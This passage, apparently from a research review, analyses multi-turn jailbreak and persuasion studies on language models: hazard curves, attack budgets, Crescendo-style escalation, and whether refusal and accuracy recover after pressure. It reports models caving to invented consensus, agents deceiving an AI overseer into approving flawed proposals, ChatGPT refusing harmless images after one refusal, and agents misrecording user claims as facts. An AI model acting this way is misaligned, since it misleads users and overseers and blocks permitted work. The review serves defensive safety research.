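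Longer training examples help. An earlier project with the same name, *LongSafety* (2024), trained models on safety examples of up to 32,000 tokens and found improvements at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens as well. But they may not always be necessary. Lowet and Kurzeja's internal defences still worked with 65,536 tokens of padding, although their training documents averaged only about 2,500 tokens.

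## Rounds and strength of persuasion

A user can respond to each refusal with another argument. Each round gives the user another chance and makes the context longer. The model's latest reply also becomes part of that context and influences its next reply. A user can also press harder within a single round, for example by claiming that every reviewer disagrees with the model rather than just asking whether it is sure.

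### Three ways to count failures by turn

Let h(t) be the hazard at turn t, the chance that the model fails at that turn if it has not failed before. Survival, S(t), is the chance that a conversation has had no failure up to and including turn t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

If the hazard is 10% on the first turn, 20% on the second and 5% on the third, survival after three turns is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68%. The attacker's cumulative success, 1 − S(t), is then 32%. Each added turn multiplies survival by at most 1, so cumulative success can't fall, whether the hazard is rising or falling.

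The share of unsafe replies at each turn is a third quantity. It includes conversations that failed earlier, and it can rise or fall between turns because a model may go back to refusing. In a set of four invented conversations, one fails at every turn from the second onwards, one only at the third, one only at the first, and one never fails.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 25% | 33% | 50% | 0% |
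| Cumulative success | 25% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Unsafe share of replies | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The unsafe share at a given turn cannot exceed cumulative success, since any conversation with an unsafe reply at that turn has failed at least once. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* also summarizes results in a single number, the average number of turns before failure within the length of the test. In this example it is 1.75, the sum of the four survival rates (75%, 50%, 25% and 25%).

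The curve of cumulative success flattens even under a constant hazard, as it does with independent attempts, so flattening doesn't show that the model is becoming more resistant. Whether the curve levels off below 100% depends on how fast the hazard falls. The next table compares two invented hazards that both start at 20%. One halves every turn, and the other is 20% divided by the turn number.

| Cumulative success by turn | 1 | 3 | 5 | 100 |
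|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard halves each turn | 20% | 32% | 34% | 35% |
| Hazard is 20% divided by the turn | 20% | 33% | 39% | 66% |

In the second row, survival follows a power law with an exponent of 0.2. A three-turn test could hardly distinguish the two cases.

### Studies in which most failures come early

In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), one language model played a user who wanted a persuasive essay against an established fact, such as evolution or the Holocaust. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each played both the user and the target, in every combination, across 540 five-turn conversations. An attack succeeded if the target wrote a one-sided essay at any turn. The hazards in the table were calculated from the rounded cumulative rates.

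| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and 5 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative success | 6% | 22% | 26% | about 28% |
| Hazard | 6% | 17% | 5% | about 3% |

The simulated user's instructions help explain this shape. The user was to make a new argument at turns 2 to 4 and ask for the final version at turn 5. If the target refused in the first two or three turns, the user was to present the essay as a fictional character's work. The biggest change of approach therefore came early, and the last turn added no new argument.

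Rates also varied widely between targets, which the average doesn't show. Opus wrote such an essay in 17% of conversations at the first turn and in 51% by the fifth, when the figure was 24% for Qwen and 11% for Grok. Requests for creationist essays succeeded 59% of the time, while requests for Holocaust denial never succeeded more than about 1% of the time.

The near-zero result is partly due to the attackers. Qwen, playing the user, declined to ask for Holocaust denial at the first turn in every conversation that Nogueira and colleagues classified. Opus and Grok did ask in about 55 of their 60 conversations and never got an essay. That is good evidence of strong resistance, but a true success rate of 5% would produce no essays in 55 tries about 6% of the time.

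Attacks succeeded even earlier in *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For each of four open target models, the researchers trained a separate small model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques over five turns. The table gives the hazards calculated from their cumulative results on 543 harmful requests.

| Target | Hazard, turn 1 | Hazard, turn 2 | Hazard, turn 3 | Success by turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
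| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 34% | 7% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 67% | 23% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64% | 44% | 6% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 76% | 28% | 94% |

Most of these successes needed only one message, so they provide little evidence about the power of a long conversation. The training also favoured speed by dividing the reward for a harmful reply by the turn number, so a success at turn 1 earned five times as much as one at turn 5. Without this weighting, successes against Qwen2.5 7B came later and were slightly less common (90.4% instead of 93.0%). The same classifier set the reward and judged the final test, so the attacker may have learned to exploit some of the classifier's errors.

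The effect of persuasion can take more turns to level off in other settings. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had one AI research agent try to steer another towards an unproductive line of work. Prompting the first agent to persuade raised the rate at which the other changed course in this way by 21 percentage points. The test allowed up to 16 turns, because shorter conversations had much less influence and longer ones added little.

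### A study in which replies keep getting worse

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) let conversations continue after the first failure and measured the share of safe replies at each depth. Depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model played the user and kept pursuing the request.

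For the short conversations, both sides wrote two versions of every message, and the researchers followed every branch. For the long ones, they ran 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that the judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 4, labelled safe.

| Model and request | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
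| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The assistant grew less safe even as the simulated user's messages grew safer. After a depth of 30 to 40, the judge labelled about half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the conversation, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. The earlier conversation therefore seems to matter, since the replies should have improved if they depended only on how harmful the latest message was. Once an assistant has partly complied, its own replies become examples for it to continue, much like the fictitious exchanges in many-shot jailbreaking.

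But a message that looks harmless, such as a request to add more detail, can still ask for harmful content because its meaning depends on what came before. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this, and they don't claim that the number of turns alone causes the decline, because repetition, length and earlier concessions increase along with it. Running equally long conversations on harmless subjects and then making the harmful request would help separate these causes.

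Two requests are also too few to show how common the decline is. The results depend on a single automated judge, and the researchers note that a hostile conversation may influence how a judge scores the replies. If the judge became stricter as the conversation grew more hostile, scores would decline somewhat even if the replies didn't get worse.

### How far the results really conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies count. The essay study and *PsychJail* count only the first success in each conversation, while Salmani and Lewis count a conversation as unsafe at every turn where the model is still failing. If a model that has failed once tends to keep failing, the share of unsafe conversations can rise even as the hazard falls.

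The medical conversations with GPT-OSS-20B show how this could work. At depth 101, 72% of replies were unsafe, so at least 72% of the conversations had failed by then. If no conversation recovered after its first failure, the share of safe replies would equal the share of conversations that had not yet failed. The hazard would then average about 13% per reply between the first and sixth replies, and only about 1.1% per reply from the sixth to the 51st.

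That later figure is close to the essay study's, where the hazard averaged about 1.4% per turn over turns 4 and 5. A hazard that low looks like a plateau in a five-turn test, but if it held through turn 51, cumulative success would grow from 28% to about 60%. Nogueira and colleagues expect ten or more turns to change little, but they did not test this. The hazard might well fall further, since the remaining conversations would increasingly involve the most resistant targets and topics.

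This comparison is weakest in assuming that models never recover. If they often return to refusing, the unsafe share at each depth understates how many conversations have failed by then. The true hazard of a first failure between the sixth reply and the 51st could then be higher or lower than 1.1%, and it would be zero if every conversation that ever failed had done so by the sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis labelled every reply, so their data could provide both the time to the first failure and the rate of recovery.

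The attackers differed as well. *PsychJail* rewarded early success, and the essay study's simulated user ran out of new instructions by turn 5. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user pursued the same goal for dozens of turns and could build on anything the assistant had conceded. An attacker who stops at the first success never reaches those later turns, so a curve of first successes can't show how much more harm would follow if the conversation continued.

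### Changes in the user's messages

The risk of failure at a given turn may depend on how the user has been pressing the model. Li and colleagues studied this in 36,951 turns from the nine models they had challenged after a correct answer. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between successive messages. A large jump in meaning raised the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o.

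They call these jumps semantic drift, but the user was not changing the subject in the ordinary sense. Every challenge came from one of eight templates, which included asking whether the model was sure, insulting it, appealing to expertise and suggesting a particular wrong answer. A large jump often meant that the user had switched to another kind of challenge. The higher hazard may therefore come from the new challenge rather than the abruptness of the switch.

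Cumulative drift, the sum of all the jumps so far, appeared to protect the models. Higher drift was associated with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the model. Li and colleagues infer that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually. They regard the effect as real because two kinds of statistical model agree on it, but each kind has a bias that could produce the same result.

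One kind predicts survival time from summaries of the whole conversation. Cumulative drift is a sum, so it tends to grow with every turn a conversation survives. If every jump between turns is 0.4, a conversation that fails at turn 3 has accumulated 0.8 and one that lasts eight turns has accumulated 2.8. High totals would then go with long survival even if drift had no effect.

The reported accuracy of one such model adds to this concern, because its prediction error drops from 0.265 at round four to 0.000 at round eight, which is implausible for a real forecast. The summaries may have revealed how long each conversation lasted, but the drop could also come from how the scoring treats conversations that reach the final round.

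The other kind of statistical model compares conversations that have reached the same turn. This removes the arithmetic problem, but selection can still bias the model's estimates. Suppose half the questions are robust, with a hazard of 5% whatever the user does. The rest are fragile, with a hazard of 10% after a small jump and 60% after a large one. At turn 1, some users make a small jump and others a large one. At turn 2, all users make a large jump.

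| Jump at turn 1 | Conversations that survive turn 1 | Fragile questions among survivors | Hazard at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 93% | 49% | 32% |
| Large | 68% | 30% | 21% |

The earlier large jump seems to cut the later hazard by a third, but it made no conversation safer and only removed more of the fragile questions before turn 2. This kind of selection could explain the protective effect, though the published results don't establish how much of the effect is real. Another passage in the paper points the opposite way. High-risk conversations, described as the top quarter by cumulative drift, last a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk ones last 7.8 or more.

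Scripted challenges make a fairer test possible. The researchers could calculate the drift planned for all eight rounds before each conversation starts, and use that figure even if the model fails at round two. They could also randomize the order of the challenges and compare conversations about the same question. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) similarly compares attempts at the same harmful request when it estimates how the attacker's language affects AI agents. It gives each request its own baseline hazard, so differences in difficulty between requests can't be mistaken for an effect of language.

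### Warning before the first failure

A monitor can predict failures without knowing their cause. The one that Li and colleagues built estimates, at each turn, the chance of a failure within the next two turns:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t).

If estimated survival is 80% at turn 3 and 60% at turn 5, the risk at turn 3 of failing by turn 5 is 25%. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk passes a set level. In a test on 140 conversations, it raised an alarm before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also raised an alarm in 19% of the 52 that didn't fail. A simpler monitor based only on drift caught 62% of failures, with false alarms in 32% of the other conversations.

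About 87% of the conversations with an alarm went on to fail, but nearly two thirds of all conversations in the test failed. If the monitor had the same error rates in a service where 1% of conversations fail, only about 4% of flagged conversations would fail. Ordinary users might trigger fewer false alarms than the scripted challengers did, so the monitor needs testing on ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues ran it on recorded conversations and did not test whether acting on an alarm would prevent failure.

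*Conf-Guard* (2026) aims to guarantee a minimum probability of stopping a conversation before an unsafe reply reaches the user. It examines each reply before the user sees it. If the reply at turn t is unsafe, the system withholds it and the conversation ends with the reply from turn t − 1. This lets the system judge an actual reply instead of predicting a future one, but it has to generate the harmful text first.

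### Does a conversation add more than fresh attempts?

An attacker with ten messages can send them all in one conversation or start a new conversation with each. Early comparisons seemed to favour the single conversation, but they compared human attackers with automated ones, so skill differed too. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier results in which people attacking over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated single-message attacks succeeded on fewer than 10% against strong defences.

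*MultiBreak* (2026) tested the same harmful goals in single messages and in multi-turn conversations. In the five categories where single messages worked least well, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. This gain is somewhat exaggerated because the categories were chosen for their low single-message scores, and a few of those scores will have been low by chance. *MultiBreak* also grouped its conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak had required, so its six-turn conversations are not a random sample of six-turn attempts.

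The hazard offers another way to test this. If the attacker started a new conversation each time with the same kind of opening, the easiest requests would succeed first, and the average hazard could only stay level or decline. A rise therefore shows that later turns have an effect beyond that of repeating the first.

In the essay study, the hazard rose from 6% at turn 1 to 17% at turn 2, too large an increase for repetition to explain. The *PsychJail* attacker's hazard also rose against Mistral 7B, from 63% to 76%. Against the other three targets it fell from the start, as it would if the attacker were only repeating attempts. A rise doesn't prove that the conversation helped, because the second message may have been better than the first. Sending the second message alone, at the start of a new conversation, would show whether it was.

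Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, show how much extra attempts can contribute to a multi-turn attack's success. They ran five published attacks on 159 HarmBench requests under two budgets. The large budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 messages to the target. The small budget allowed 10, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The last column of the table counts a success only when three different judges agree. The target is GPT-5.

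| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 11% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 25% |

Three of the five attacks lost between a third and more than half of their success under the small budget. Their original designs let them backtrack, change approach or start again, so more attempts accounted for much of their apparent strength. Crescendo, which moves gradually from harmless questions towards the real request, lost none of its success. Under the strictest scoring, it rose from last place to second.

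Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of repeating a whole conversation. One used the same general strategy every time and relied on random variation in the wording, while the other used a different planned strategy for each run. The fixed strategy reached high success within the first few runs, and the varied strategies eventually caught up. Repeating one good strategy can therefore replace planning many different ones. The experiment doesn't compare conversations with single messages, so it doesn't show how much the additional turns contribute.

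A better comparison would give both kinds of attack the same number of replies from the target, the same attacker model and the same judge. It would also need a control described in *SoK*, a conversation of similar length that doesn't build towards the harmful request. If both conversations worked equally well, length would be responsible, but if only the purposeful one worked, the order and content of its steps would matter.

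In prompt injection, the number of turns can vary while the number of chances for the attack to succeed stays fixed. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, hid an invented dialogue in material that an agent retrieved, so the agent read it all at once and never answered the individual turns. Adding invented turns left the attack success rate roughly flat, though the agent did steadily worse on its user's real task.

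This fits the idea that real rounds help partly by giving the attacker more chances, but an invented dialogue also differs from a real one because its fictitious assistant always cooperates and nothing in it responds to the agent's objections. Including an invented dialogue as plain text still sometimes had a large effect on attack success, raising it from 17.5% to 60.9% on Qwen3 in one benchmark but lowering it from 50.1% to 16.6% on Llama 4 in another.

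### Stronger pressure in the same number of rounds

Researchers can count turns but have no natural unit for the strength of an argument. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, uses a fixed series of escalating challenges. Nine models first gave a verdict on material such as a possibly toxic comment, then faced ten turns of pressure to change it. The models gave their verdicts on either a two-option or a five-point scale. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the original at the first and tenth turns, averaged over all models and tasks.

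| Pressure | Two options, turn 1 | Two options, turn 10 | Five points, turn 1 | Five points, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claim of expertise | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of the four | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

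(A separate table in the paper gives 62 to 91% for the adaptive persuader, depending on the task. It may count a verdict as changed if any of the three persuader models succeeded.)

At turn 1, the first four challenges rank in the intended order on both scales. By turn 10, mild doubt has overtaken the counterargument on both scales, so the order of strength depends on how many times the user repeats the challenge. On average, the first three challenges have little effect after turn 2, and invented consensus levels off around turn 4. Only the adaptive persuader, a second model that writes each challenge in response to the conversation so far, keeps gaining through turn 10.

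Variety alone doesn't explain the adaptive persuader's success. On 13 of the 14 tasks, mixing the four set challenges worked less well than repeating the strongest one, invented consensus, word for word.

The response scale also affects the shape of the curve. With two options, verdicts tended to change at the first turn or not at all. On the five-point scale they shifted gradually, and the study counted a change only after a move of at least two points. A model could therefore yield for several turns before the measured failure rate rose.

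Even without pressure, each model changed between 2 and 9% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the question or made trivial changes to the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7% of its verdicts after a single challenge, only slightly more than it did without pressure. GPT-5 changed 32% after a single challenge, several times its rate without pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest model without pressure, at 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. How consistent a model is without pressure is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists persuasion.

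On the tasks with known answers, 56 to 63% of the changes under set challenges moved away from the right answer, and 70% did so under the adaptive persuader. The rest were corrections. A judge that changed its verdicts at random would also make more errors than corrections if most of its verdicts were right to begin with, so these percentages alone don't show that persuasion is more likely to overturn correct verdicts than wrong ones.

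The study deliberately used difficult, borderline items, which raised the rate of changed verdicts under scripted challenges but apparently not under the adaptive persuader. In a check on one safety task with ordinary items, scripted challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, while the adaptive persuader's rate was about the same, at 70.3% compared with 69.7% on the difficult items.

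A persuader's skill is hard to measure with a single number because its success rate depends on the target. In the essay study, three Qwen3.5 attackers ranging from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters each succeeded in 27 to 28% of conversations against the largest Qwen3.5 model, while Opus succeeded in 40%. Changing the target made a larger difference. Every attacker tested persuaded the older Qwen2.5 7B at least 78% of the time. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude 4.6 Opus, acting as the persuader, changed 70% of its own verdicts and 47% of those made by other companies' models, whereas Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 19% of its own and 36% of other companies'.

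Harsher methods don't always have more effect. Smith and colleagues asked an AI agent to get flawed proposals approved by another AI agent acting as overseer. Instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points on average, instructions to persuade by 19, and instructions to coerce by only 6. Many agents did not follow the instruction to coerce, but among those that did, the increase was about 15 points. Part of each increase came from extra attempts, because agents given these instructions could continue after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the overseer's first decision.

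Pressure can also come from an agent's working conditions, without anyone trying to persuade it. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents access to dangerous tools and raises the pressure on them in fixed levels. Every model faces the same sequence of messages whatever it does, so a difference between two models can't come from a more skilful attacker. However, the results for adaptive persuaders suggest that a fixed sequence could miss failures that a responsive opponent would cause. The benchmark finds that a model's general capability is largely unrelated to its tendency to choose unsafe options.

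## What remains after the pressure stops

A user who has pushed a model towards a wrong answer may later drop the subject or admit the mistake. The model may then behave as it did before, or it may show hysteresis, meaning that its answers depend on past pressure as well as present pressure.

A full recovery test raises the pressure in steps and then lowers it through the same steps in one conversation. The steps might be a mild suggestion of a wrong answer, a firm claim and flat insistence. The conversation is longer by the time the pressure falls, so the tester also needs a control conversation of equal length in which the user never goes beyond the mild suggestion.

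### Where the past is stored

A language model with fixed weights and no outside memory computes each reply only from the text in its context. Its chance of failure is therefore a function f(h, x), where x is the latest message and h is the conversation before it. If someone pasted the transcript of a week-long argument into a new session, the model would be as likely to fail on the next message as it was in the original session. Any lasting effect of earlier pressure (hysteresis) comes from the retained text, and its size is f(h, x) − f(no history, x).

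The word "hysteresis" comes from physics, where the standard example is iron. Two pieces of iron in the same magnetic field can differ in magnetisation because they were in different fields earlier. The text retained in the context corresponds to the magnetisation, so the word fits as long as "present pressure" means the latest message. If it meant everything in the context, a model of this kind couldn't show hysteresis. The text is also much easier to reset than the iron, because deleting it returns the model exactly to its starting point.

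Commercial products may store information about a conversation outside it, such as in notes that carry over between chats or a warning flag on a session. Deleting the conversation would leave the notes and the flag in place.

### Pressing for a wrong answer and then withdrawing it

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) measured what remains after a user presses for a wrong answer and then asks the model to ignore it. The test used seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many fields.

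A fixed procedure picked one wrong answer at random for each question. The user suggested this answer, then said they were fairly sure of it, then insisted on it, and the model answered after each message. The user then suggested that the model might ignore this preference, and finally told it to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only. All earlier text stayed in the context.

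The measure is the probability of the chosen wrong answer after the reset, minus its probability in a clean context with no pressure. Shnaidman read these probabilities directly from the model's output for each option letter, so random variation between sampled replies doesn't affect the measure. A difference of zero would mean the probability had returned to its level without pressure.

| Gap after an ordinary reset | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
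|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.499 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.011 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.272 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.247 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.058 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.481 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.009 | 0.274 |

On average, the probability of the wrong answer was 0.101 in a clean context and 0.404 after the reset, a gap of 0.303. Every model had a larger gap on the harder benchmark. The two smallest models did badly on both benchmarks, but size doesn't fully explain the results, since Mistral 7B did far worse than Qwen2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B overcorrected and became less likely to choose the wrong answer than if nobody had suggested it.

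The reset helped some models much more than others. On MMLU-Pro, it lowered the probability of the wrong answer from 0.971 to 0.343 for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 0.887 to 0.833 for Gemma 2 2B. Many of the remaining errors were on questions the model could otherwise answer. After the pressure and reset, Mistral 7B missed 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions that it got right in a clean context, and Qwen2.5 14B missed 31%.

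### Length, mention and pressure

The gap could come from the conversation's length or from the wrong answer appearing in it, so Shnaidman replaced the pressure with other text and kept the final reset.

| Text before the reset | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.002 |
| Neutral conversation of the same length | −0.007 |
| The wrong answer, quoted as a claim that is not evidence | 0.046 |
| The wrong answer, labelled as unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
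| A remark that some people mention the wrong answer | 0.165 |
| Three rounds of pressure | 0.303 |

Length alone had no effect, but a single neutral mention of the wrong answer produced more than half of the full gap. Shnaidman concludes that mere mention can't explain the result, but this holds only for the gap as a whole. The comparison also favors the pressure condition, because the wrong answer came up three times under pressure and only once in the other conditions. A control with three neutral mentions would show how much the pushing itself adds.

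In another control, the user pressed just as hard for the correct answer. After the reset, the models gave that answer an average probability of 0.755. In a clean context, the four models with a full breakdown answered only 51% of the questions correctly, so the effect of pressure towards the correct answer also seems to persist. The lasting effect is probably a general pull towards whatever was favoured in the conversation.

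After the pressure on Qwen2.5 1.5B stopped, Shnaidman also changed the option letters. The model chose the wrong answer's old letter about as often as chance would predict, but it chose the same wrong answer under its new letter 55 to 60% of the time. It had therefore retained the content of the claim, not just the letter.

### Which remedies restore the model

Shnaidman compared eight recovery methods across the 14 model-benchmark pairs. A pair counted as restored only if it passed five checks, including a gap of at most 0.025 and an accuracy loss of at most one percentage point.

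| Remedy | Earlier conversation | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| Developer's instruction to ignore unsupported claims | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| Model told to verify the answer first | Kept | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | Replaced | 11 of 14 |
| Reconstruction of the task | Replaced | 12 of 14 |
| Only the reset message kept | Removed | 14 of 14 |
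| Fresh context | Removed | 14 of 14 |

(By the stated thresholds, at most one pair should pass after an ordinary reset. The second may be Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, whose gap of −0.058 passes only if negative gaps of any size are acceptable.)

A fresh context was certain to score perfectly, because its prompt has the same wording as the clean one and a fixed model gives the same probabilities for the same text. Of the two replacements, the summary was a fixed text stating that the conversation had concerned a factual question and that no user claim counted as verified. The reconstruction listed the question and options and stated that it excluded earlier claims. Neither indicated which answer the user had pushed, yet the summary failed in three pairs and the reconstruction in two. Those failures must come from the change of wording, which shows how strict the checks are. But rewording can't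 account for the 11 or 12 failures out of 14 under the instructions that kept the history, so those instructions were much weaker.

A summary written by a model might do worse than the fixed text, because it could repeat the user's claim.

The gap nearly disappeared only when all three pressure messages were removed. On five pairs with large gaps, the average gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the strongest message, 0.278 (60% of the original) with only the mildest suggestion left, and 0.001 with no messages left. A filter that deleted only the most insistent message would therefore achieve little.

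The last remedy kept the whole conversation and added a passage marked as trusted evidence. Compared with an ordinary reset, it raised average accuracy from 0.368 to 0.929 and cut the share of questions on which the model chose the pushed answer from 41.2% to 4.3%. However, Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmarks' own answers, and accuracy was far above what the models achieved in a clean context, so the passage supplied the answer more than it restored the model's own judgement. A source marked as trusted can outweigh the user's earlier claims, but a real system would first have to find and check such a source.

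### What the test leaves open

The questions had fixed options, and the models were small by current standards. In exploratory runs with open-ended answers, the effects were weaker and varied more between models. The pressure also followed a script that repeated the wrong answer outright, which real users may not do.

The retained text included the user's claims and the model's own replies. A model that has given the wrong answer three times may repeat it to stay consistent with those replies, even if the user's claims no longer influence it. Replacing the wrong replies with correct ones, while leaving the user's messages unchanged, would separate the two causes.

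Another limitation is that the user raises the pressure in three steps but withdraws it almost at once, without returning to the firm claim or the mild suggestion. The results therefore show what remains at zero pressure, but not whether the model recovers gradually or keeps the wrong answer until the pressure falls below some point.

### Does refusal come back?

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced the Crescendo attack in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, which provides the best-known early evidence of a history effect for harmful requests. They took a short conversation that led Llama 2 70B to write profanity and tested it with some steps removed. The model accepted the second request 36.2% of the time when it came first, and 99.99% of the time after a harmless opening question and the model's answer. It accepted the third request 17.3% of the time without that opening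 and 99.9% of the time with it.

The wording of the current request still mattered. With the same history, acceptance fell below 1% when the third request named the forbidden word indirectly instead of pointing back to the model's previous answer. These figures come from a single mild example, and Russinovich and colleagues estimated acceptance from the first word of the reply. The figures are therefore evidence that history can matter a great deal, but they don't establish how much it usually matters.

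*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a possible explanation based on the model's internal states. When the model received a full Crescendo conversation, its states for the final exchange were close to those typical of harmless text. When it received only the final turn, the states formed a separate cluster.

Both results concern pressure that is still building. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), Yang, Xiao and colleagues tested what happens afterwards. They attacked 15 older models in the first turn, then asked a different harmful question in plain words. The table shows the share of follow-up questions that got a harmful answer. Each range covers four kinds of first-turn attack.

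| Model | Unrelated question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2–4% | 14–25% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3–11% | 10–18% |
| Mistral 7B | 38–62% | 59–93% |
| Average of 15 models | 20–29% | 53–65% |

Models seem to start refusing again more often when the subject changes, though the results for related and unrelated questions aren't comparable. Yang and colleagues asked the related questions only after a successful attack, but asked the unrelated ones whether or not the attack had worked. Many of the related questions, such as one about how the first step affects the second, are also harmless on their own. The main results don't include the same plain questions asked without any history, so they can't show how much of the 20–29% the first turn caused. Some of these models may answer many plain harmful questions even without it.

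A more direct test compares answers to the same question after different conversation histories. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) first had three open models answer series of similar questions, many of them harmful. On one set, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying, a difference of 57 percentage points. The difference on a second set was 59 points. But neighbouring questions were alike, so a model might refuse two in a row because both deserved refusal. When the questions came in random order, the link between one reply and the next was much weaker.

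Simhi and colleagues then held the question fixed on Llama 3.1 8B and varied only whether the model had just refused. The differences shrank to about 17 and 5 points. The comparison isn't exact, because this test used one model and only questions it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Still, much of the apparent persistence in the first test probably came from the questions. For sycophancy, the fixed-question differences were about 20 and 13 points. The team also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but not on refusal, because the companies' own filters could have interfered.

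A model can also stay cautious after the pressure stops. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) ran 30 sessions in the ChatGPT web interface, which labeled the model GPT-5.1. Each session began with a request to remove a watermark from a photograph, which ChatGPT refused. It then refused 116 of 120 requests for harmless images, such as a coffee cup on a table, but still wrote code when asked. In ten control sessions without the photograph, it refused none of the 40 image requests. The refusals didn't become less frequent during the few minutes each session lasted, and only starting a new chat ended them.

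This looks like strong hysteresis, but the cause could be either the retained text or a flag that the product attaches to the session. The control sessions also contained no photograph, so the image may matter as much as the refusal. Uploading the same photograph with a harmless request would separate the effect of the image from that of the refusal.

None of these studies compares a clean context with one in which the user has applied pressure and then withdrawn it for harmful requests, as Shnaidman did for facts. Salmani and Lewis interpret the continued decline in their long conversations as dependent on history, but their simulated user never reduced the pressure.

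### Pressure that outlasts the conversation

A new chat removes the retained text, but many AI agents now write notes for later use. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that the user then doesn't need to repeat a belief, because the memory system can put it back into the context.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks on 16 models, each running in two agent frameworks. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right, and the agent records this as a preference. The researchers then delete the conversation and leave only the agent's notes. In a later chat, the agent is asked for a decluttering guide for clients and writes one that tells them to catalogue and keep everything.

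The later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs in which it hadn't. Some questions lead models towards the claim even without a note, so at most the 32.5-point difference can come from memory. But the agents chose what to save, and may have saved the claims they were already inclined to accept. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the difference to 28.4 points. Adding or removing notes at random would better isolate the effect of memory.

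Newer models do much better overall. In one framework, GPT-5.5 failed 70.8% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Sol, failed 15.2% of the time. But the notes still raise the failure rate. Across the newest model in each of four families, the rate was 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent also gave the claim more authority in its notes than the user had, recording it as a stable preference, a fact or a standing procedure. In 25.0%, the note left out that the claim came from the user.

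Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. These are the failure rates for later questions on the same subject.

| Remedy | Framework 1 | Framework 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Agent told to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

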